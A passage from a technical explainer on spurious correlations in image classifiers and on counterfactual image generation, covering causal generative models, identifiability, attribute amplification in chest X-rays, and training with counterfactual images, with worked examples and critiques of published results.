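The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. The same happens in the two-pixel example.

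### Scale and pretraining

Larger training sets seem to help, but their contents matter too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 public models from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets. The amount of training data correlated with robustness at 0.41 to 0.59 across the settings tested. At the same scale, models trained on curated data had worst-group accuracy up to 25% higher than models trained on unfiltered data. Since the models were not built for a controlled experiment, other differences between them may explain part of these results.

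A model built on a pretrained one can also inherit its dependence on spurious cues. *SpurLens* (2025) describes simple linear classifiers trained to recognise objects from the output of the vision component of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. These classifiers still did worse on pictures without the usual cue. More training examples narrowed the gap, but by very different amounts for different classes. The gaps were similar in size to those of the complete model, which suggests that much of the dependence comes from the vision component and not from the language model.

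The pretraining method may also matter. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that, of three models with the same architecture, the one trained with a method called DINO relied least on regions outside the object. But *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work on ImageNet in which the training data had more influence than the training method.

### Changing the data or the objective

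A remedy that works for a statistical skew can fail for a geometric one. In the two-pixel example, showing the exceptions nine times as often makes the two kinds of photograph equally influential, so the ground's weight stays at zero. But repeating an example doesn't change the max-margin classifier, because that classifier already has to fit it. In the example with noise pixels, reweighting would therefore change the course of training but not the classifier it converges to. Discarding typical photographs until the groups are equal does change that classifier, but it leaves a smaller dataset that the network can more easily overfit.

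Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using weight decay to counter statistical skews, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier. By the same reasoning, it can't correct a geometric skew. It may also do harm in other settings. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that, in linear regression with a similar penalty, strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature when its strength is near the value that minimises error on ordinary test data. If a developer tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data, a slightly weaker penalty than the one chosen would therefore reduce that reliance.

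For geometric skews, Nagarajan and colleagues propose changing the objective to scale down the margins of the exceptions, so that fitting them is as hard as fitting the rest. This requires knowing which images are exceptions, whereas the losses of Puli and colleagues don't.

Unlike copies, new pictures of exceptions act on both causes. They even out the proportions and increase the norm needed for memorisation. With 10,000 noise pixels, memorising 5,000 different exceptions would take a norm of about 1.4, while classifying by the animal takes a norm of 1. Pictures of cows on beaches are scarce, which is one reason researchers try to generate them instead of collecting them.

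## How is an image with one factor changed generated, and how could we know it is right?

Recolouring the ground in a photograph of a cow to look like sand leaves out side effects, such as the light that real sand would reflect onto the cow. To get closer to the picture the camera would have taken, researchers train a network to approximate the unknown equation that turns a scene into an image, then rerun the network with one factor changed. The output can look real and still be wrong, and there is usually no true picture to compare it with.

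### Abduction, action and prediction

A *deep structural causal model* is a structural causal model in which neural networks replace the unknown equations. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) proposed a general way to build one and compute counterfactuals with it. The computation uses the same three steps that answered the earlier question about the cow on sand: infer the noise terms (*abduction*), replace the equation of the variable to be changed (*action*), and run the equations again with the same noise (*prediction*).

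One of their test cases is a set of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. The brightness i of a digit with stroke thickness t is

$$i := 64 + 191\,\sigma(0.5\,\varepsilon + 2t - 5)$$

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a digit has thickness 2.5 and brightness 183, and we want to know how bright it would have been with thickness 1.5. In the abduction step, we solve the equation for the noise term ε. At t = 2.5, 2t − 5 is zero, and (183 − 64)/191 is about 0.62, which is σ(0.5), so ε = 1. The digit is brighter than usual for its thickness, since with ε = 0 its brightness would be about 160. In the action step, we set t to 1.5. In the prediction step, we compute the new brightness, keeping ε = 1, and get 64 + 191 σ(0.5 − 2), or about 99.

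A digit of thickness 1.5 with ε = 0 has a brightness of 87. The counterfactual digit is dimmer than the original but still brighter than usual for its thickness, because it keeps the original's noise. If we set the brightness instead, the thickness would stay at 2.5, because brightness doesn't affect thickness.

### Learning the equation for the image

Brightness has a simple formula that we can solve for the noise. For a photograph or a scan, a network has to learn both the equation and a way to work back to the noise. Pawlowski and colleagues use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image and its known attributes into a short code z, and the decoder turns the code and the attributes back into an image μ. The decoder's image is usually a little blurry, so part of the original is left over. In the simplest version of the method, this remainder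 carries over unchanged, and the counterfactual image is

$$X' = X + \mu(z, \text{new attributes}) - \mu(z, \text{old attributes})$$

Pawlowski and colleagues trained such a model on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model's variables include each person's age and sex, the volume of the brain, and the volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled cavities that look dark on the scan. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a ventricle has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.70 for the true ventricle volume and 0.30 for a larger one. The remainder is 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08. To keep fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce, the method adds this remainder to the new prediction, which gives a counterfactual pixel of 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

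In the generated scans, increasing the age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisably the same. Changing the brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. These changes are plausible, but nobody knows what the scanned person's brain would have looked like at another age. Pawlowski and colleagues stress that any conclusion depends on the assumed causal model being correct. Their method also requires that every variable in the graph is recorded and that there are no unobserved confounders.

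For the digits, the true counterfactual is known because Pawlowski and colleagues wrote the true equations themselves. When they increased the thickness by 2, the full model's images differed from the correct ones by an average of 17.6 per pixel. A model that left out the effect of thickness on brightness had an error of 31.8, because it made the digits thicker but not brighter. A third model, in which the image depended on neither attribute, left the digits unchanged and had an error of 41.6. Without the true equations, the researchers could not have detected that the wrong graphs produced wrong counterfactuals.

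Other kinds of generator carry out the same three steps differently. A *normalising flow* is a network that can run backwards exactly, so abduction needs no approximation, but each of its intermediate results has to be as large as the image. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. It can't recover the noise from an image by itself, so researchers add an encoder and train the discriminator to distinguish real images paired with their inferred noise from generated images paired with the noise that produced them.

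A *diffusion model* learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. If these steps are deterministic, researchers can also run them in reverse to turn a photograph into the noise image that would have produced it. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses this noise image for abduction, then denoises it with the changed attributes.

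### Which variables are C and S?

The methods above need labels for the attributes they change. Unlabelled photographs don't even determine which of a generator's internal variables represent the causal factor C and which the spurious factor S. Suppose C measures an animal's build, S measures the greenness of the ground, and both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

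$$A = \frac{C+S}{\sqrt2},\qquad B = \frac{C-S}{\sqrt2}$$

A and B are also independent normal variables with the same mean and variance. A generator could start from A and B, compute C and S from them, and draw the same photographs. Changing A alone would then change both the animal and the ground. Factors with other distributions have the same problem, because each can be converted to a normal variable, mixed as above, and converted back. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can separate independent factors using unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about the data or the model.

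Pairs of pictures can supply some of the missing information. If the same animal appears on two different kinds of ground, C is the same in both pictures while A and B change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in 2021 that such pairs are enough to isolate the content as a whole, even when the content influences the style. Their proof assumes that the image determines all of its factors, that the content is identical in both pictures, and that the style can vary sufficiently between them.

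Researchers often make the second picture by cropping or recolouring the first. Whatever they alter then counts as style (S). If they recolour cows, coat colour becomes part of S, even when it helps determine the label.

### One dataset, several counterfactuals

Labels for the factors are still not enough to determine the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example with photographs of faces labelled for gender, age and grey hair. In the data, 20% of the young men and 40% of the old men have grey hair. We take a photograph of a young man without grey hair and ask how likely he would be to have grey hair if he were old.

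One model that fits the data says he never would. In this model, whatever determines a person's age also determines the hair directly, so changing the age alone has no effect on it. A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair, and no common cause of the two, excludes this model. Two others have the right graph, reproduce the data and still disagree:

- In one, separate and unrelated chance events determine a man's hair when he is young and when he is old. The probability is then 40%.
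- In the other, ageing can add grey hair but never remove it. Of 100 young men, 20 are already grey, and 40 would be grey if they were all old. The additional 20 must come from the 80 who aren't yet grey, so the probability is 25%.

The probability is at most 50%. It would reach 50% if making the young men old removed the grey hair of all 20 who had it, so that all 40 grey-haired old men came from the other 80. This is biologically absurd, but neither the data nor the graph rules it out.

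Features without labels are even less constrained. Suppose half of young people and half of old people smile. In one model, ageing doesn't change a person's expression, while in another it turns every smile into a neutral expression and vice versa. Both models produce the same distribution of photographs and fit the same graph.

A counterfactual is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data and the assumptions produces the same result. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the distribution of counterfactual images is not identifiable from labelled images and a causal graph, however many images there are. A generator can therefore reproduce the training data perfectly and still generate the wrong counterfactual image.

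They offer a weaker guarantee instead, which covers only the labelled features that the user chooses. If the generator follows the correct graph and reproduces the distribution of labels and images, its counterfactual probabilities for those features fall within the narrowest range that the data and the graph allow. For the grey hair, this range is 25% to 50%. An editing tool that changes only the signs of age and keeps everything else as close as possible to the original would give 0%, which is outside the range.

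Pan and Bareinboim tested image generators on coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top. The digit and its colour were correlated through a common cause, and the digit also influenced whether there was a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave the digit red and, at least 66% of the time, remove the bar. A conditional VAE was likely to change the colour and hardly ever removed the bar, while a counterfactual generative network kept both the colour and the bar. Pan and Bareinboim's own generator, which they built around the causal graph, produced results within the range the graph allows.

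The guarantee is useful when a cow is moved from grass to sand. If the graph has no arrow from the ground to the animal, the guarantee permits only one value for the animal, which must remain a cow, so the image can keep its label as a training example. The guarantee doesn't cover the pose, the fence or the shadows unless someone has labelled them. It also assumes that the labels can be read from the image without error and that the generator fits the data exactly, which a trained network only approximates.

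### Assumptions that leave one answer

Stronger assumptions about the equations can remove the ambiguity. For example, if we assume that ageing never removes grey hair, the answer must be 25%. Similarly, in the equation for the digits, more noise always means more brightness. But an image has many noise terms, and they have no single order from low to high.

Suppose the noise in the two pixels of the earlier camera is independent and has the same distribution. The photograph of the half-hidden cow had noise of −0.6 in the animal pixel and +0.1 in the ground pixel, so its counterfactual on sand was (0.4, −0.9), which the classifier labelled "camel". A second camera could work identically on grass but swap the two noise terms on sand. Both cameras would produce the same distribution of photographs on either ground, so laying turf or sand at random wouldn't reveal which camera took them.

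With the second camera, the counterfactual for this photograph is (1 + 0.1, −1 − 0.6) = (1.1, −1.6), as though the fence no longer hid the cow. The classifier scores it 2 × 1.1 − 1.6 = 0.6 and predicts "cow". With the first camera we would conclude that moving this cow to sand changes the prediction, and with the second that it doesn't.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives conditions that rule out such a swap. Mainly, the mechanism must turn noise into images with the least possible movement, measured by the average squared distance. The first camera satisfies this because it only adds a fixed amount to each pixel. The second moves the noise further than necessary. If the noise is also independent of the image's causes and has as many dimensions as the image, then only one mechanism fits the data for a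 given noise distribution, under some smoothness conditions.

The theorem shows which counterfactual follows from the least-movement assumption, but not whether real scenes obey it. The two cameras produce identical photographs, so more photographs can't distinguish them. Anyone using the theorem still has to justify the assumption for the scenes in question.

During training, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues pair samples of noise with nearby images, forming the pairs among images with the same attributes. If a batch mixed cows on grass with cows on sand, the pairing could assign one region of the noise to grass and another to sand. The noise would then carry information about the ground, when the two are supposed to be independent.

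One test of the method was to reconstruct a whole ellipse from one of its points and that point's angle, a task with a known correct answer. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier model. The same method without the least-movement pairing had an error of 2.3%, so most of the improvement came from other differences between the models. The pairing mattered much more when the model generated the answer in two steps instead of 50. The error was then about 1% with the pairing and 34% without it.

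### Scoring images without the right answer

Without true counterfactuals to compare against, researchers check whether generated images have the properties that correct ones should have. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) used four such checks to compare three kinds of generator on digits, faces and brain scans.

*Composition* measures whether the generator reproduces the original image when nothing is changed. To test this, the generator infers the noise and regenerates the image with the same attributes, once or ten times in a row. *Effectiveness* measures whether the intended change is visible and the other attributes have the right values. Predictors trained on real images estimate the attributes of the generated ones. *Realism* compares the statistics of generated and real images. *Minimality* measures whether the image changed no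 more than necessary, using distances between a network's encodings of images.

The table gives some of the results. The hierarchical VAE is a VAE with several layers of codes. Lower is better in the first three and last three rows.

| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, faces, once | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Composition, faces, ten times | 0.424 | 0.200 | 0.462 |
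| Composition, brain scans, once | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Effectiveness, digit after changing it (accuracy) | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Effectiveness, beard after changing it (F1) | 0.296 | 0.441 | 0.233 |
| Effectiveness, ventricle volume after changing it (error) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Realism, faces with the larger graph | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Minimality, faces with the larger graph | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.304 |

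The composition scores for faces come from a model with only two attributes, smiling and eyeglasses. The larger graph includes age, gender, beard and baldness. The hierarchical VAE did best on most measures and datasets. The GAN produced the most realistic faces with the larger graph but didn't preserve the person's identity or the background. The three models' minimality scores hardly differed.

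None of the generators handled every attribute well. When Melistas and colleagues changed a person's age, all three generators scored about 0.02 out of 1 for baldness. They attribute this to how few bald people were in the training data. Both the generator and the predictor learn from such data, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed. The images were also small, at 64 × 64 pixels for the faces, and the hierarchical VAE failed when they tried it at 256 × 256.

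Perfect scores on composition, effectiveness and realism can't establish that a counterfactual is correct. The two-pixel camera that swaps its noise terms reproduces the original exactly if the ground stays the same. Its pictures on sand have the same distribution as real ones, so they are perfectly realistic and every predictor does as well on them as on real pictures. The three scores therefore can't distinguish it from the other camera.

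The camera without the swap would score better on minimality, since its counterfactual is closer to the original. But the smallest change isn't always correct, as the grey hair example shows. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, who use composition and effectiveness themselves, warn that such measures "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity".

### Attribute amplification in chest X-rays

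Melistas and colleagues found that the hierarchical VAE's images at first did not reflect changes to the attributes of faces. They corrected this with an extra round of training that used predictors to check whether each generated image had the intended attributes. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of training can introduce a new error.

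Xia and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays, and generated versions with the patient's sex, race or disease status changed. The disease was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In their assumed graph, sex, race and disease don't influence each other, so changing the sex should leave the signs of disease as they were. But in the edited X-rays, healthy patients looked healthier than in the originals, and ill patients showed stronger signs of disease. They call this *attribute amplification*.

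This happened because training used *hard labels*, which record an attribute as either present or absent. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion and the predictor gives the real X-ray a 65% probability of disease. The hard label is 1, so when the generator changes the patient's race, training also rewards it for raising the predicted probability of disease towards 100%. The generator therefore learns to exaggerate the effusion, even though only race was supposed to change.

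Xia and colleagues replaced the hard labels of unaffected attributes with *soft labels*, the predictor's own outputs for the real image. In the example, the target for disease becomes 65%, so exaggerating the disease doesn't lower the generator's loss. The attribute to be changed keeps its hard label.

They measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it. The predictors were trained on real X-rays, so a higher AUC than on real images indicates amplification.

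| Attribute changed | Attribute measured | Real images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Disease | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Sex | Race | 93.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| Race | Disease | 94.2% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Disease | Race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |

Amplification can create a spurious correlation in a dataset that had none. If a hospital has mostly X-rays of men and adds copies edited to look like X-rays of women, amplification will make the signs of disease stronger in the images of women. A model trained on the combined images could treat mild signs differently depending on the patient's sex, even though sex and disease are unrelated in the original data.

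Soft labels only partly fix the problem. The attribute that changes is still exaggerated, with an AUC for disease of 98.1% after an intervention on disease. Soft labels preserve only what the predictor responds to, so a sign of disease that it misses could still change. Xia and colleagues also trained new predictors on edited images alone and tested them on real ones. For X-rays edited to change the sex, the AUC for predicting sex was 79.6% with hard labels and 90.0% with soft labels, compared with 99.6% after training on real images.

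Skipping the extra training doesn't work either. Predictors trained on the resulting X-rays with changed disease status had an AUC of only 30.4% for disease, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Presumably the generator had barely changed many of the images, so they were labelled with the new disease status but still looked like the old one.

### Amplification in diffusion models

Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such training. To make a requested change clearly visible, developers often use *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the influence of the attributes c on the image. It approximates sampling from

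$$p^{\omega}(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{\omega}$$

where ω is the strength of the guidance and ω = 1 means no exaggeration. The attributes in c include those that should stay the same. Suppose an edit should only add a smile to a young person's face, and two candidate pictures differ only in how young the person looks. The probability of "young" is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Without guidance, this makes the first 1.5 times as likely as the second. With ω = 2.5, the factor is 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, so the edit also tends to make the person look younger.

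*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, which appeared at a conference in 2026, uses separate strengths for attributes that the intervention affects and for those it shouldn't affect:

$$p(x)\;p(c_{\text{affected}}\mid x)^{\omega_1}\;p(c_{\text{unaffected}}\mid x)^{\omega_2}$$

The causal graph determines the groups. The first contains the changed attribute and its effects, and the second contains the rest. Developers can then raise ω₁ without raising ω₂ or retraining the diffusion model. The formula assumes that the two groups are independent given the partly denoised image.

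On chest X-rays, intervening on sex with ordinary guidance changed the AUC for attributes outside the intervention by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 points with separate guidance strengths. The older method with soft labels changed it by 5.7 points in this comparison, much more than in the 2024 paper. The figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 paper measures change from real images, whereas the later paper generally measures it from unguided generation.

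The method still needs labels and a graph from somewhere else, and developers have to choose the strengths by trial and error. In one example, ordinary guidance added glasses to a person who was only supposed to smile. A measurement based on the labels for smiling, sex and youth wouldn't record the glasses.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid both guidance and the extra training with predictors. On chest X-rays, they compared their model with a hierarchical VAE from 2023. After an intervention on disease, the AUC for race differed from its value on real images by 0.6 points for the new model and 16.0 points for the older one. The AUC on real images was about 95%, so the older model's AUC must have fallen, which means its images lost information about race rather than amplifying it. But the new model reproduced age less accurately. After interventions on age, the age predictor's average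 error differed from its error on real images by 0.84 years, compared with 0.45 for the older model.

The least-movement version also did better than an ordinary flow when race changed and worse when disease changed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the true causes may not be independent as this version assumes, or that their approximation of the least movement is too coarse. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

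For some factors, the generated image can be compared with a real image taken after the factor has changed. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest checking a generated image of an aged brain against a second scan of the same person a few years later, although more than age may have changed by then. Backgrounds are easier to test with objects that stay still. Someone could photograph a mug on a wooden table, put a white cloth under it without moving the mug, the camera or the lamp, and photograph it again. The second photograph is very nearly the true counterfactual, including the light that the cloth reflects onto the mug.

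## Does training on counterfactual images make a classifier ignore spurious factors?

An inaccurate counterfactual image can still be useful for training. If a generator moves a cow to sand and gets the shadows wrong, the classifier can still learn from the image that cows can appear on sand. For this to work, the label must be correct and the new background must be independent of it. Ordinary generator samples usually have correct labels, but backgrounds that are correlated with them.

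### Copied backgrounds and random ones

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 90% of the cows but only 10% of the camels are on grass. A generator trained on these photographs learns this correlation. If we use it to generate another 500 cows and 500 camels, about 450 of the new cows will be on grass. The dataset is now twice as large, but the rule "grass means cow" is still right about 90% of the time.

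If a coin toss decides the ground in each new picture instead, the ground matches the animal in half of the new pictures and in 70% of the combined 2,000. With n generated pictures for each real one, the share of matches is

$$\frac{0.9+0.5\,n}{1+n}$$

so even nine generated pictures per photograph only bring it down to 54%. Reversing the ground in one copy of every photograph is more efficient. The combined set then has 500 cows on grass and 500 on sand, and likewise for the camels, so the share is exactly 50%.

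These figures matter only if the network treats real and generated pictures alike. If it can tell them apart, for example by a blurred outline, it can learn to use the ground in real photographs and ignore it in generated ones, even though the correlation in the combined set is low.

### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger designed their counterfactual generative network, which produced the ostrich with the texture of a strawberry, so that a user can choose each factor separately. One network draws a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. Another draws a texture f that fills the whole frame, and a third draws a background b. A fixed formula blends them pixel by pixel:

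$$x = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot b$$

At a pixel on the object's outline, the mask might be 0.7, the texture's brightness 0.5 and the background's 0.9. The blended pixel is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The formula has no term for light that the background reflects onto the object.

ImageNet has no labels for shapes, textures or backgrounds, so Sauer and Geiger use four losses to train each network for its role. The *reconstruction loss* compares the blended picture with one that BigGAN generates from the same noise and class label. The *shape loss* pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 and is meant to keep the object's share of the frame between 10% and 90%. For the *texture loss*, they cut 36 small patches from the region where the mask is highest, arrange them in a grid, and train f to resemble it. The patches preserve details such as an eye but not the object's outline. For the *background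 loss*, they run a network that detects conspicuous objects on b, and training reduces what it detects until the object has disappeared.

Without the texture loss, the mask grew to cover about 90% of the frame and the texture network drew the entire scene. Without the background loss, the mask shrank to about 10% and the background network drew the entire scene. With all four losses, the factors separated, but the pictures became less realistic. Their Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated pictures are, was 130.2, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. The method also depends on earlier supervision, since the object-finding network was trained on more than 10,000 pictures.

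During this training, the shape, texture and background networks all receive the same class label. Afterwards, each receives its own random label, so the shape of a cow is equally likely to appear with any texture and any background. In the experiments on digits, the classifier learns to predict the shape network's label, which the other two labels don't help it predict.

Sauer and Geiger tested this on three datasets of digit images in which colour or texture almost always indicates the class in the training set but is random in the test set. In double-coloured MNIST, the colours of the digit and the background both indicate the class. In Wildlife MNIST, striped and veined textures replace the colours. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

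| Training data | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With plain GAN samples | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Plain samples hardly helped, as expected, because their generator copies the correlation. The counterfactual images almost solved the problem, but only because Sauer and Geiger specified that shape was the causal factor. Invariant risk minimisation, which has to infer from several training sets which correlations are stable, reached 78.9% on the double-coloured digits with five such sets.

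They also show how one could use several training sets to identify the causal factor. They trained one classifier on each factor and tested it on data with correlations of 90%, 95% and 100%. The shape classifier was right about 85% of the time in all three, while the accuracy of the background classifier rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. Shape is the factor to choose because its classifier's accuracy is stable, even though the background classifier is more accurate at the strongest correlation.

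### A smaller background gap on ImageNet-9

For photographs, Sauer and Geiger gave the classifier three output layers, one each to predict the shape, texture and background labels. On a real photograph, the classifier averages the three predictions. Each training batch was half real and half counterfactual images. They then measured the background gap on ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds from their own class (Mixed-Same) or a random class (Mixed-Rand).

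| Training data | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and counterfactual images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Mixed-Rand pictures only | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand narrowed by 4.0 points: accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Mixed-Same and rose by only 1.2 on Mixed-Rand. Some loss on Mixed-Same is expected, because a classifier that stops using the background can no longer benefit from backgrounds that match the object. But for a user who needs objects recognised in unexpected places, the benefit was 1.2 points. The test has 4,050 pictures, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of pictures alone.

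A small gap isn't enough, as the last row shows. A classifier trained only on Mixed-Rand pictures had almost no gap, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier on objects with random backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger suggest that its smaller training set may be the reason.

Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining 3.3 points to differences between generated and real images. If the ImageNet-9 figures come from averaging the three output layers, the layer they trained to recognise backgrounds could also contribute. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

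### Retesting the method under confounding

In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy and colleagues propose a more flexible generator, which changes one labelled attribute at a time. If nearly all sevens are red, for example, the generator learns from the few sevens in other colours how to turn a digit red without changing its class, then applies that change to other digits. Two auxiliary networks check that the intended attribute has changed and the other has not.

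The main test uses double-coloured digits. In the training images, the colours match the class 95% of the time, the digits 0 to 4 are always thin, and the rest are always thick. On test images without these correlations, ordinary training reached 43.3% accuracy, the network of Sauer and Geiger 47.5%, and the new method 92.4%. Part of the improvement may come from an extra loss that makes the classifier's outputs more similar for images of the same class.

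The poor result for the older network is hard to interpret because Reddy and colleagues report using only 1,000 of its counterfactual images, compared with 15,000 from their own generator in this test. They write that using more of the older network's images made the result worse, but Sauer and Geiger found on their own digits that fewer than 10,000 images barely helped and that adding more always improved accuracy.

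Reddy and colleagues also tested hair-colour classification on CelebA and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 79.6%. But the test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that called everyone blond would have scored 100%.

### Steering an existing generator

The method in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* needs no labels for the factors. Mao and colleagues shift pictures along directions inside BigGAN, as they did to measure nuisances in ImageNet. They use the 60 directions along which BigGAN's internal features vary most. For each new picture, they choose a direction and draw the step size at random, in the same way for every class, so the step carries no information about the label.

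However, the random step is added to a picture that BigGAN has already generated for a given class. If BigGAN's cows usually stand on grass, the step will move some of them elsewhere, but cows may still appear on grass more often than camels do. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions remove only some of the correlation.

They also alter real photographs. Recovering a photograph's position inside the generator lost too much detail, so they transfer the style of the steered pictures to the photographs instead. The classifier φ then minimises

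$$L = \ell(\varphi(X),Y)+\lambda_1\,\ell(\varphi(X_{\text{int}}),Y')+\lambda_2\,\ell(\varphi(X_{\text{itr}}),Y'')$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. X contains the original photographs, X_int the steered pictures and X_itr the restyled photographs, each with its own labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2 for ResNet-152, the larger of the two networks they tested.

ObjectNet is a suitable test because its rooms and viewpoints are randomised. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-152 on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. "Standard" augmentation crops and mirrors the training pictures, and "added" augmentation also rotates them and changes their colours.

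| Training data | Standard augmentation | Added augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| With plain GAN samples | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| With blends of two photographs (Mixup) | 34.27% | 38.61% |
| With steered pictures | 34.47% | 39.21% |
| With steered pictures and restyled photographs | 34.69% | 39.38% |

Most of the gain that Mao and colleagues report comes from rotating and recolouring the images. Their method scores 39.38%, against 30.00% for the published benchmark, but this augmentation accounts for 7.43 of the 9.38 points. With the same augmentation on both sides, their method adds 1.95 points and is only 0.77 points ahead of Mixup, which uses no causal model.

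Even the 1.95-point figure may slightly overstate the gain, because Mao and colleagues trained the larger network for another 40 passes through the data in every condition except "ImageNet only". They trained the smaller ResNet-18 equally long in all conditions, and its gain with added augmentation was 2.61 points, from 24.42% to 27.03%. The method therefore seems to help, but by much less than nine points.

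The improvement may not come from randomising the nuisances. ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet's own validation pictures rose from 78.57% to 79.59%. Those pictures have the same kinds of correlation as the training data, so a classifier that only stopped using the background should do slightly worse on them. The rise suggests that the steered pictures also help by adding variety. Their advantage over plain GAN samples doesn't rule this out, because they are also more varied than those samples.

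### What does the theorem about interventions guarantee?

Mao and colleagues support their method with a theorem about interventions that randomise some nuisances and leave others alone. Their target is again P(y | do(x)), which is sensible only if the image causes the label. With an unobserved confounder, the data can't determine this probability but can limit it. If an intervention sets the randomised nuisances to s, then

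$$P(y,x\mid s)\ \le\ P(y\mid do(x))\ \le\ P(y,x\mid s)+1-P(x\mid s)$$

The width of this interval is 1 − P(x | s). According to the theorem, if one intervention makes x more probable than another does, the first one's interval lies inside the second's. Developers should therefore choose the intervention that maximises P(x | s).

The interval is almost useless for photographs, because x is one particular picture and its probability is tiny. Even if there were only a million possible pictures, all equally likely, the lower limit would be at most 0.000001 and the upper limit at least 0.999999.

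Mao and colleagues hope that tighter intervals for different labels will overlap less. But the lower limit for "cow" can exceed the upper limit for "camel" only if P(x | s) is greater than ½, so a single picture would have to appear more than half the time. Their estimates of log P(x | s) rise from about −5.3 to −5.1 as the intervention gets stronger. If these are natural logarithms of the probability in the theorem, the interval's width shrinks from 0.995 to 0.994.

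Accuracy rose with these estimates. Networks trained only on generated pictures improved from 17% to 40% on ImageNet as the interventions became stronger. But Mao and colleagues computed the estimates from held-out ImageNet photographs, so a higher estimate also means that the generated pictures cover real ones better, which would improve accuracy on its own.

The proof has another problem. It assumes that the randomised nuisance, S₁, is independent of the label once the image is known. The other nuisances, S₂, are still confounded with the label, so the graph contains the path

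$$S_1 \rightarrow X \leftarrow S_2 \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

Holding the image fixed opens this path at X, and nothing else blocks it, because neither S₂ nor U is fixed. The randomised nuisance and the label can therefore be dependent given the image, so the assumption does not hold in general.

A camera with one pixel illustrates the consequence. Strong sun and sand each brighten the pixel by one unit, and fog hides the animal completely. Sand covers the ground in 60% of the photographs. The team working in sandy country labels every animal "camel", and the other team labels every animal "cow". Somebody then randomises the sunlight, and a photograph has a pixel value of 1.

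In weak sun, this value requires sand and has probability 0.6. The label is then always "camel", so the interval for "camel" runs from 0.6 to 1. In strong sun, the same value requires bare grass and has probability 0.4. The label is then never "camel", so the interval runs from 0 to 0.6. The two intervals share only the point 0.6, which contradicts the theorem, since it implies that the first lies inside the second because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. The true value is 0.6 in both cases, because setting the pixel would not change which team labels the photograph.

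Both intervals are valid, and a higher P(x | s) still makes an interval narrower, but the narrower interval need not lie inside the wider one. It would if S₂ could be recovered exactly from the image, since fixing the image would then fix S₂ and block the path. It would also lie inside if the intervention randomised every confounded nuisance, but the theorem is meant for interventions that don't.

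### Removing the object or replacing its surroundings

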